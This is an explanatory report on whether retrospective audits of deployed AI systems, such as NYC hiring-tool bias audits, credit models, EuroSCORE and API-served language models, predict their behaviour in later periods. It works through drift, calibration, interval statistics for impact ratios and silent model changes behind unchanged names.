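# Do retrospective audits of deployed AI predict how it behaves in the next period?

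## What a retrospective audit measures and what relying on it assumes

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic check against criteria set beforehand. Companies and public bodies commission audits to show that they comply with a law, to support a claim about a product or to find faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates audits by timing. A retrospective audit evaluates what a system has already done, while a prospective audit takes place before release or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen.

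A retrospective audit measures a deployed system's behaviour from the records it has left. The audit period is the time those records cover. The reliance period is the later time for which someone treats the result as grounds for keeping the system in use. The auditor can measure behaviour only in the audit period, but the decision to keep using the system concerns the reliance period.

### Examples from four fields

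Eightfold AI sells hiring software that includes a Matching Model, which rates a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five stars. According to the company's *Responsible AI* (2026), the auditing firm BABL AI audited the model in March 2026 on records from January 2024 to December 2025 (the audit period). New York City lets employers use a hiring tool for up to a year after its bias audit, so the period of reliance on this audit (the reliance period) can run to March 2027, when the oldest records will be more than three years old.

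A bank must wait for borrowers to repay or default before it can check whether its credit model predicted defaults correctly. An audit finished in early 2026 may therefore describe loans from 2024, and the bank will use it to justify loans in 2026 and 2027. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classifies the model evaluations called for in the US Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7 as internal audits, meaning self-assessments without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest.

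*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a check of EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the deaths in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. For a surgeon who cited that comparison in 2012, the audit period was 2001 to 2011 and the reliance period had just begun.

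Eightfold also sells an AI Interviewer, in which one large language model (a system that generates text) questions candidates and another scores the transcripts. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers this product, but only its comparisons by sex and by age (above and below 40) are retrospective. They use real interviews from January to December 2025. Eightfold had too few records to compare racial groups, so it had a language model play 238 candidates from each group.

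An audit can also use old records without measuring how a tool behaves in use. The accounting firm PwC (2026) published a bias audit of a hiring tool, which the auditor based on the firm's job applications from June 2025 to April 2026. PwC had not yet deployed the tool at the time of the audit and planned to distribute it no earlier than 17 June 2026, so the auditor had no past use to measure.

### The audited number

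Most audit results are averages, or comparisons of averages. Write x for the information about one case (a CV, a loan application, a patient's record), f(x) for what the system returns, y for what later happened, and m for the measure the auditor applies. With n cases in the audit period, the audited number is

A = (1/n) × [m(f(x₁), y₁) + m(f(x₂), y₂) + … + m(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

For an error rate, m equals 1 where the system was wrong and 0 where it was right. For the share of candidates who pass a screen, m equals 1 if the candidate passes and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on y.

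An audit's conclusion can depend on the choice of measure, m. Some US courts have used COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared groups' false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had marked as high risk, and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. So, for a decision about next year, evidence that one measure is stable is not evidence that another is.

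Four measures recur in hiring, credit and medicine.

The selection rate is the share of a group that a tool moves forward. In PwC's records, 41,972 of 53,448 men passed (78.5%), as did 25,627 of 33,578 women (76.3%).

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For PwC's women it is 76.3 / 78.5, or 0.97. For the men, who have the highest rate, it is 1.00.

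Some hiring tools score candidates and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If every candidate's score rose by the same amount, the median would rise too, and the scoring rates would stay the same. An employer who interviews everyone above a fixed score would then have more people to interview, but an auditor who looks only at scoring rates would miss that change.

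Ranking accuracy, also called AUROC or the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a model gave risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who died, and 20% and 5% to two who survived. The model gave the higher risk to the patient who died in three of the four possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so its ranking accuracy is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

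Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 5% risk of death and five of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. If three die, it has overestimated the risk, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.6.

### Five reasons why the next number can differ

If the auditor repeats the calculation at the end of the reliance period, the result can differ by chance or because someone changed the model f, the mix of inputs x changed, the same inputs led to different outcomes y, or people or software recorded the cases differently.

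An organisation that rents a model from a provider can easily overlook a change of model, because it sends requests to a model name and the provider decides which model handles them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) introduces the term "temporal validity" for the period over which an audit result remains true of the system behind that name. Facchini points out that anyone who accepts a result for a year implicitly assumes that the system will behave stably for that year.

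A small example separates the effects of changed inputs and changed outcomes on a model's error rate. Last year 80% of a lender's borrowers were salaried and 20% were self-employed. Its credit model misjudged 5% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed, for an overall error rate of 8%. This year the self-employed make up 40% of borrowers and, after a bad year for small firms, the model misjudges 25% of them. The overall error rate is now 13%. It would have been 11% if only the mix of borrowers had changed. Three of the five added percentage points therefore come from the change in the mix, and two from the change in outcomes among self-employed borrowers.

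Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. Let Z₀(x) be the average of m among cases with inputs x in the audit period, and Z₁(x) the same average in the reliance period. Let E₀ and E₁ stand for averaging over the mix of cases in each period. Then, for an unchanged model and leaving chance aside,

A₁ − A₀ = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

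The bracket is the effect of input shift, a change in the cases a system receives or in how people record them. The last term is the effect of outcome shift, a change in the outcomes that follow the same inputs, which machine learning researchers call concept drift.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the order of the calculation. If the lender had applied the new error rates to the old mix first, it would have attributed one point to outcomes and four to the mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier source of the same split, handles this by comparing outcomes on a third mix of cases and counting the input shift in two steps, from the old mix to the third and from the third to the new. Changing the order doesn't help with a kind of case that was absent from the audit period. A lender that had no self-employed borrowers last year has no old error rate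 for them, so its audit gives no grounds for a forecast about them.

The formula also assumes that f stayed the same. If f changed, Z₁ differs from Z₀ even where every outcome is the same, and an auditor who applies the formula will wrongly attribute the difference to a change in the world. For a retrained model, *TRACE* (2026) runs the old and new versions on one fixed population and bounds the change in error with separate terms for the model, the inputs and the sampling gaps. Most users of a rented model cannot do this once the provider has withdrawn the old version. It therefore makes sense to determine whether the model has changed before interpreting any other difference.

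Changes in recording are harder to see, because the auditor has only the record. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. A follow-up survey found that the clinicians with high figures had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about the definition. If a hospital replaced a high-recording clinician with a low-recording one, its model would receive different inputs about identical patients. More careful measurement can also make a model's predictions worse if the model learned from careless measurements.

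Even if nothing else changes, next year's results can still differ by chance because the applicants are different people. This variation tends to be smaller when an audit covers more cases. The AI Interviewer's audit covered 395 women, so one more or one fewer scoring above the median changes women's scoring rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The Matching Model's audit covered 10.4 million assessments of women, so a single case makes no visible difference to the rate.

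A steady average can hide changes in performance, because changes can cancel out and a large change in a small group barely moves the average. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point gap may not matter clinically, but they note that the loss within some subgroup may be large enough to count as harmful. The same reasoning applies to one hospital from one year to the next.

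### How a model keeps its ranking and loses its calibration

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its ranking accuracy was 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

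A model's probabilities can also become inaccurate over time because outcomes change while its predictions stay the same. Suppose better surgery halves every patient's risk. A patient whose true risk was 8% now faces 4%, and one at 2% now faces 1%. The model still ranks the two patients correctly, but its probabilities are now twice as high as they should be.

EuroSCORE followed this pattern between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its predictions had gone from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. Its ranking accuracy varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The input shift raised the predictions, because patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, while the outcome shift lowered the death rate. The study that compared the predictions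 with actual deaths suggests that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate.

An auditor who reported only ranking accuracy would have found nothing wrong in any of those years. Leaving out calibration matters most when people act on a threshold. A doctor who recommends a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10% will order many unnecessary biopsies if the model overestimates that risk. The 2023 review that describes EuroSCORE and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* both describe calibration as more likely to fail than ranking accuracy.

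### An audit report and a certificate

An audit report describes the audit period, but most people read a certificate as assurance about the time after its date. Financial auditors have long had to distinguish the two. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets rules in *AS 2201* for auditing internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts reliable. The auditor gives an opinion on whether those controls were effective "as of the specified date". Every report must also warn that "projections of any evaluation of effectiveness to future periods" are risky, because new conditions may make the controls inadequate or staff may follow them less well.

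According to PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*, the current text of that requirement applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2017. Amendments due to take effect on 15 December 2026 concern other paragraphs. The two risks in the warning correspond closely to a changed world and a changed system. The standard also requires the auditor to ask management about changes between the specified date and the date of the report, and to add a paragraph about any new condition that arises in that period and has a material effect.

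Auditors of AI have borrowed much of this practice. Lam and colleagues, who work at BABL AI, model their procedure on financial audits but add a last step that certifies whether the system has passed or failed. A pass can be narrow, as in BABL AI's own letter on the AI Interviewer. The opinion covers only whether Eightfold's bias testing met the audit criteria "as of" 29 June 2026, and it does not certify that the tool is free of bias. The letter includes a warning that the synthetic interviews may differ from real ones, but no sentence about future periods like the one financial auditors use.

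Medicine has the same difficulty with the word "validated", which readers may wrongly take to mean approved for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues would stop calling models validated at all. They call a single validation study "only a snapshot" and say that every prediction model has an expiry date, which usually goes unstated.

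## Turning the audit result into a forecast and measuring its chance error

The simplest forecast an employer can draw from last year's audit is that next period's rate will equal last period's. This no-change forecast will miss somewhat through chance alone, and anyone can estimate the likely size of the miss from the counts in the audit report. It makes sense to do this first, because a change smaller than the chance error is weak evidence that anything other than chance caused it.

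### What New York City's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must test a hiring or promotion tool for disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups, intended or not. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires the auditor to calculate selection rates (or scoring rates) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two, which makes 23 groups under the city's categories. The auditor must also state how many people had an unknown sex or race, and may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The result supports use of the tool for one year.

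In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says that auditors should work from records of the tool's real use. Several employers may pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the department has not said how many are too few. The law doesn't limit how old the records may be or require an employer to do anything about a bad result.

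Eticas, a company that sells bias-audit software, would allow only the last 12 months of records (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). But a shorter period leaves fewer records, and halving the number of records makes the chance error about 1.4 times as large.

### The interval around an impact ratio

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

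Statisticians usually calculate the chance error of a ratio on its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, and taking logarithms makes the errors roughly symmetrical. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and x₁ and x₂ the numbers of people selected, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the log ratio is

SE = √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂].

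For the city's example, the standard error is √(0.53/555 + 0.52/667), or 0.042. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which here means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.085, giving 0.90 to 1.06.

This is a confidence interval for the true ratio, meaning the ratio the tool would produce with an unlimited number of applicants of the same kind. If many auditors repeated the exercise with fresh applicants, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio. The upper end is above 1 because the tool may slightly favour women. If women had the higher rate next year, they would become the reference group under the city's definition, and the men's ratio would fall below 1.

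The formula treats every record as independent. If one person applies for ten jobs and the tool reads the same CV each time, those ten records carry less information than records from ten different people. Eightfold's audit of its Matching Model counted assessments rather than people, so the formula may understate the audit's chance error.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Someone deciding about next year wants to know what figure next year's audit might produce. That figure will have its own chance error, so a prediction interval allows for the error in both years' figures. If next year's audit is about the same size as this year's, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, and the interval in the city's example widens to 0.87–1.10.

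Suppose the women's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.89. The new figure is within the prediction interval, so chance alone could explain the drop. But it is outside last year's confidence interval, so an employer who checked it against that interval would conclude that something had changed. Even when nothing has changed, the result of a repeat audit of the same size will fall outside the first audit's 95% confidence interval about 17% of the time.

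### The four-fifths rule

Employers and auditors often judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients, even though the auditors thought it was a flawed target.

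The rule's federal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still face liability for disparate impact because the opinion lacks the force of law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected to be issued in November 2026 and to take effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The city's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio, so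 auditors there must calculate it whether or not the federal guidelines are withdrawn.

### Small groups

If the tool selects 20 of 50 applicants from one group, their selection rate is 40%, compared with 48% for the 1,390 men in the city's example. The ratio is 0.83, so the group passes the four-fifths rule. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.59 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage to a modest advantage.

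Four-fifths of 48% is 38.4%, which for 50 people is 19.2. The group passes with 20 selections and fails with 19. If the true ratio stays at 0.83, next year's figure will fall below 0.8 about 41% of the time, allowing for some variation in the men's rate as well. (With the men's rate fixed at exactly 48%, the chance is about 45%.)

The table repeats this calculation for larger groups with the same 40% selection rate. The last column assumes a true ratio of 0.83 in both years.

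| Group size | Selected | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.59 to 1.18 | 0.51 to 1.36 | 41% |
| 200 | 80 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 1.07 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.73 to 0.95 | 20% |

Even with 1,000 people, the chance is one in five because 0.83 is close to the threshold. For the women in the city's example, whose ratio is 0.979, the chance is less than one in a million.

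Small groups also produce false alarms. If the tool's true selection rate is 48% for every group, a group of 50 will still show a ratio below 0.8 about 9% of the time. With ten such groups in one audit, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is roughly 60%. The city's definition raises that chance further, because it uses whichever group happened to have the highest selection rate as the reference.

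Personnel psychologists have known about the problem for decades. Morris and Lobsenz set out significance tests and confidence intervals for the impact ratio in 2000. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated hiring decisions and found that the four-fifths rule often signals adverse impact when the underlying groups do not differ.

In the city's own examples, a change involving one or two people can shift the ratio. In one example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. In another, 34 of 76 women and 50 of 92 men score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. If one woman just above the median had swapped places with one man just below it, the ratio would have been 0.78.

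Nearly equal ratios can also support different conclusions when the groups differ in size. In the first example, the ratio is 0.84 for 390 Black applicants (interval 0.74 to 0.96) and 0.85 for 41 Native American applicants (interval 0.60 to 1.21). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap for Black applicants, even though their ratio passes the four-fifths rule. The interval for Native American applicants is so wide that it is consistent with both a large gap and no gap.

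The 2% exemption only partly deals with this, because it depends on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. The second example covers 168 people, so a group of four exceeds 2% and the auditor must report a ratio for it. In an audit of ten million people, the auditor could leave out a group of 100,000, whose ratio would be very precise.

### Choosing a tool because of its good result

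The no-change forecast is also too optimistic when someone picks a tool because its audit looked good. Suppose an employer compares ten tools, each with a true ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants and an audit as large as the city's first example. By chance, the best of the ten results will be about 0.94 on average. The employer buys that tool, and the next audit shows about 0.85, although the tool has not changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results that stand out in one period to be closer to the average in the next.

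If the tools really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. A better forecast then starts at the average of all the tools and moves only some of the way towards the winner's result. On the log scale, the fraction to move is

(variance of the true ratios) / (variance of the true ratios + variance due to chance).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and the forecast for a tool that scored 0.94 is about 0.89. An employer who has seen only one tool's audit can't calculate this fraction but can ask how many tools, periods or versions the vendor examined before publishing.

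Selective publication can have the same effect. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), searched for audits that employers had posted under the law. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they reasoned that employers were more likely to post favourable results and withhold bad ones, since a published disparity could attract lawsuits. Gerchick and colleagues warn that an auditor could choose whichever data or model gives the most flattering figures. Being free to choose the audit period makes that easier. In each case the published figure would be too optimistic as a forecast, and the intervals above do not account for this bias.

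### When the audit found no failures

Some audits look for rare failures and find none. Suppose an auditor checks 300 automated interviews and finds no case in which the tool scored the wrong person's answers. The records can't support the claim that next year's rate will be zero, although a no-change forecast would give that figure.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so this rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 interviews with no failures, the upper bound is 1%. At that rate, an employer who ran 30,000 interviews next year would expect 300 failures.

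The rule of three also helps when a tool selected nobody from a small group. The standard error formula fails in that case because it divides by the number selected. With 12 applicants and no selections, the rule gives an upper bound of 25% for the group's true selection rate. The exact bound is 22%, because the rule slightly overestimates it for small groups.

### Errors that more records do not remove

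Pooling records from several employers narrows the interval but may center it on the wrong number for a given employer. If employer A's tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while employer B's selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.96, but B's own ratio is 0.60. The pooled figure would be a poor forecast of B's next year, however many records A added. A first-time user, who has no records in the pool, must also assume that the tool will behave in its own hiring as it did elsewhere.

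Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contains. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call silent duplicates. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted audits of HireVue's hiring tools that shared some underlying analyses.

Missing information about applicants is another source of error. In the city's first example, 250 people have an unknown sex or race and the auditor leaves them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such people could matter by assigning them all to one group, with the other groups' rates unchanged. If a is the number of people known to be in the group, s the number of them selected, and u the number unknown, then the group's selection rate must satisfy

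s/(a + u) ≤ rate ≤ (s + u)/(a + u).

For the women in the city's example, this gives a ratio between 0.81 and 1.17. This range is wider than the 95% interval for chance error, 0.90 to 1.06. A larger audit will not narrow it unless the share of unknown people falls.

Of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked data on sex or race for some applicants, and in several, the people with missing data outnumbered those the audit covered. In audits that reported the number missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. That assumption is more natural, but the researchers read other work as suggesting that it was unlikely to hold.

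### How many audits exist and what they contain

According to Consumer Reports, Wright and colleagues found only 14 audit reports among 267 employers. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so that audit can't support a forecast about real candidates.

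Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios in the 13 unique reports they analysed were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. If each audit had 23 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

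All the ratios below 0.8 in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which divide the applicants into smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone. Chance probably accounts for some of these ratios but is unlikely to account for all of them, and the only way to tell which is to calculate an interval for each ratio.

The city has done little to check the quality of these reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned audit quality,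 auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its publisher, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all of the potential violations. It has since gained staff, money and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. For now, a year without a complaint from the city is poor evidence that a published audit's figures are sound.

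### Comparing one year's audit with the next

Comparing consecutive audits of the same tool directly tests a no-change forecast. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023, including audits of Eightfold's Matching Model and of tools from ADP and Paradox. They list these pairs but do not report how much the ratios changed.

Anyone comparing audits first needs to check which periods they cover. The two audits of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appeared to use records from the same period, so agreement between them would not be evidence of stability. The later audit of Paradox's tools added newer records to older ones. Such overlap makes a tool look steadier than it is. If each audit covers two years and a new one appears every year, consecutive audits share half their records, and the ratio moves by only about half the difference between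 the oldest year and the newest.

The two audits must also use the same reference group. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Changing the reference group can change every ratio in a report even if each group's selection rate stays the same. Recalculating the ratios from the counts is therefore safer, if both reports are still available. Some employers and auditors erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

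If the recalculated ratios fall outside the prediction interval, the cause may be a change in the applicants or in the tool. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble interpreting changes between 2023 and 2024 because the reports lacked a version number or any other sign of whether the vendor had substantially altered the tool.

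## Checking whether the model in use is still the model audited

When a tool's second audit differs from its first by more than chance would explain, the next step is to check whether both audits measured the same model. An employer with only one audit has to check whether the model has changed since then, because the audit supports continued use only of the model the auditor measured. For tools built on language models, the answer depends mostly on who can change the model.

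### Who can change the model

A language model consists of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs them. Some developers publish the weights. An organisation that downloads them and runs the model on its own computers decides when the model changes and can keep a copy of the audited version. Organisations that rent a model use it through the provider's programming interface (API) and have no copy.

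Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example by altering the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. A retirement is easy to notice because requests start to fail, but a redirect or a new filter is much harder because answers keep arriving in the same format.

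Holding the weights protects an organisation from both kinds of drift, but not from its own upgrades. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of four families of downloadable models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from five tests of trustworthiness. Scores moved by an average of 6.4 to 9.4 percentage points between releases, depending on the analysis. The researchers present this as a description of those releases, not a formal test, but it is still a good reason to audit each new release within a family separately.

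When a company hosts a model whose weights are published, its customers can check whether they are getting that model by running the weights themselves and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Customers can't do this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude, because only the companies and their partners hold the weights.

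### Changes behind an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the first widely read evidence. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Both versions are long out of date. OpenAI had changed the model itself, so the case is closer to product drift than to version drift.

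Clearer cases of version drift came in August and early September 2025, when faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some Claude models give worse answers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. A routing error sent requests to servers set up for texts of a different length, and affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault corrupted output on one type of chip, and a compiler bug interfered with the choice of words.

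These faults were temporary, so an audit's result would have depended on its date. A test in July would have missed them, while one on 31 August would have detected them and led anyone who relied on it for the following year to underrate the model.

The software around a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The models' names stayed the same and customers using the API were unaffected, but users of the assistant got worse results. An employer who buys a hiring tool may face a similar problem. The vendor can change its instructions to the model even if the model stays the same, and if the vendor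 rents the model, the model's provider can change it without telling the employer.

Other reported cases are harder to interpret. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. Its measure of the evaluating model's influence averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers checked the procedure and the model name and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but a fault in the measuring software could also produce eight exact zeros. Comparing the raw answers from the two months would distinguish the two explanations.

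For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes occur at random, a Fireworks endpoint has an 11% chance of going a whole year without one, and a Chutes endpoint has a 45% chance. The rates are uncertain because they come from only nine changes at Fireworks and eleven at Chutes. The method also detects changes far too small to affect a hiring decision.

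### One fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini tested how much an audit's results can change when the model's name stays the same. In the experiment, a language model plays an experienced venture capitalist and reads a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool. It decides whether to invest and, if so, how many euros to put in. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary between pitches.

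The 36 names suggest a man or a woman from one of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The elite universities are Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the comparison universities are Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Pairing each name with each university gives 216 founder profiles. Each model judged each profile 25 times, for 5,400 answers per run.

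Facchini ran the test in three rounds, on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18 and 19 October 2026, and collected 248,400 answers in total. The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from the second round, Anthropic. The founders are invented, so this is not a retrospective audit. But the mix of applicants can't change between rounds, so any difference must come from the model, the way the provider serves it, or chance.

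Only one of the four models in the first round, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. The date in the name marks a snapshot, a version that customers expect to stay fixed. Facchini compared nine effects: the premium for an elite university, the premium for female founders, five comparisons of other groups' names with White American names, and two comparisons of Chinese and British universities with American ones.

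The model offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more a year later. Facchini mainly reports Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. On that scale, the elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, the premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by 60% and 79%. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so changes at least this large would occur about once in 200 repeats if the model's behaviour had stayed the same.

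The evidence for each separate change is weaker. The 5,400 answers concern only 36 names, and answers about the same name tend to be similar. After correcting for nine tests, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every answer counts as independent (p = 0.029), but not if the names are the independent units (p = 0.585). A conclusion about founders with other names should treat names as the units, and none of the nine changes is significant on that basis. The joint test does treat names as the units, but such tests tend to give p-values that are somewhat too low when there are few units, so its p-value of 0.005 may overstate the evidence.

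The October run helps show how much the results vary over just five weeks. The elite premium was almost unchanged at 0.38, and no effect had changed detectably. No single effect changed detectably at the level of names over the year either, so the sizes of the changes are more informative. The effects for elite universities, French names, Han Chinese names and British universities moved at least four times as far over the year as over the five weeks. For female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the yearly change was at most 1.8 times the five-week change, so ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

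Facchini can't identify the cause of the change. The 2025 records lack the served-model string, which identifies the model that produced a response, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model altogether. Facchini also formed the hypothesis about this change after collecting both years' data, so the result needs independent replication. Even so, an audit based on the September 2025 figures would have overstated the elite premium for the following September and reported a French premium that had disappeared by then.

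### When a provider replaces the model

For the models that were no longer available, Facchini tested the successors that their providers offered.

| Provider | Model in 2025 | Elite premium in 2025 | Successor in 2026 | Elite premium in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | 0.47 (€16,950) | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 (€24,987) |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash | 0.42 (€32,141) | gemini-3.7-flash | 0.41 (€21,051) |
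| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 (€31,421) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 (€75,055) |
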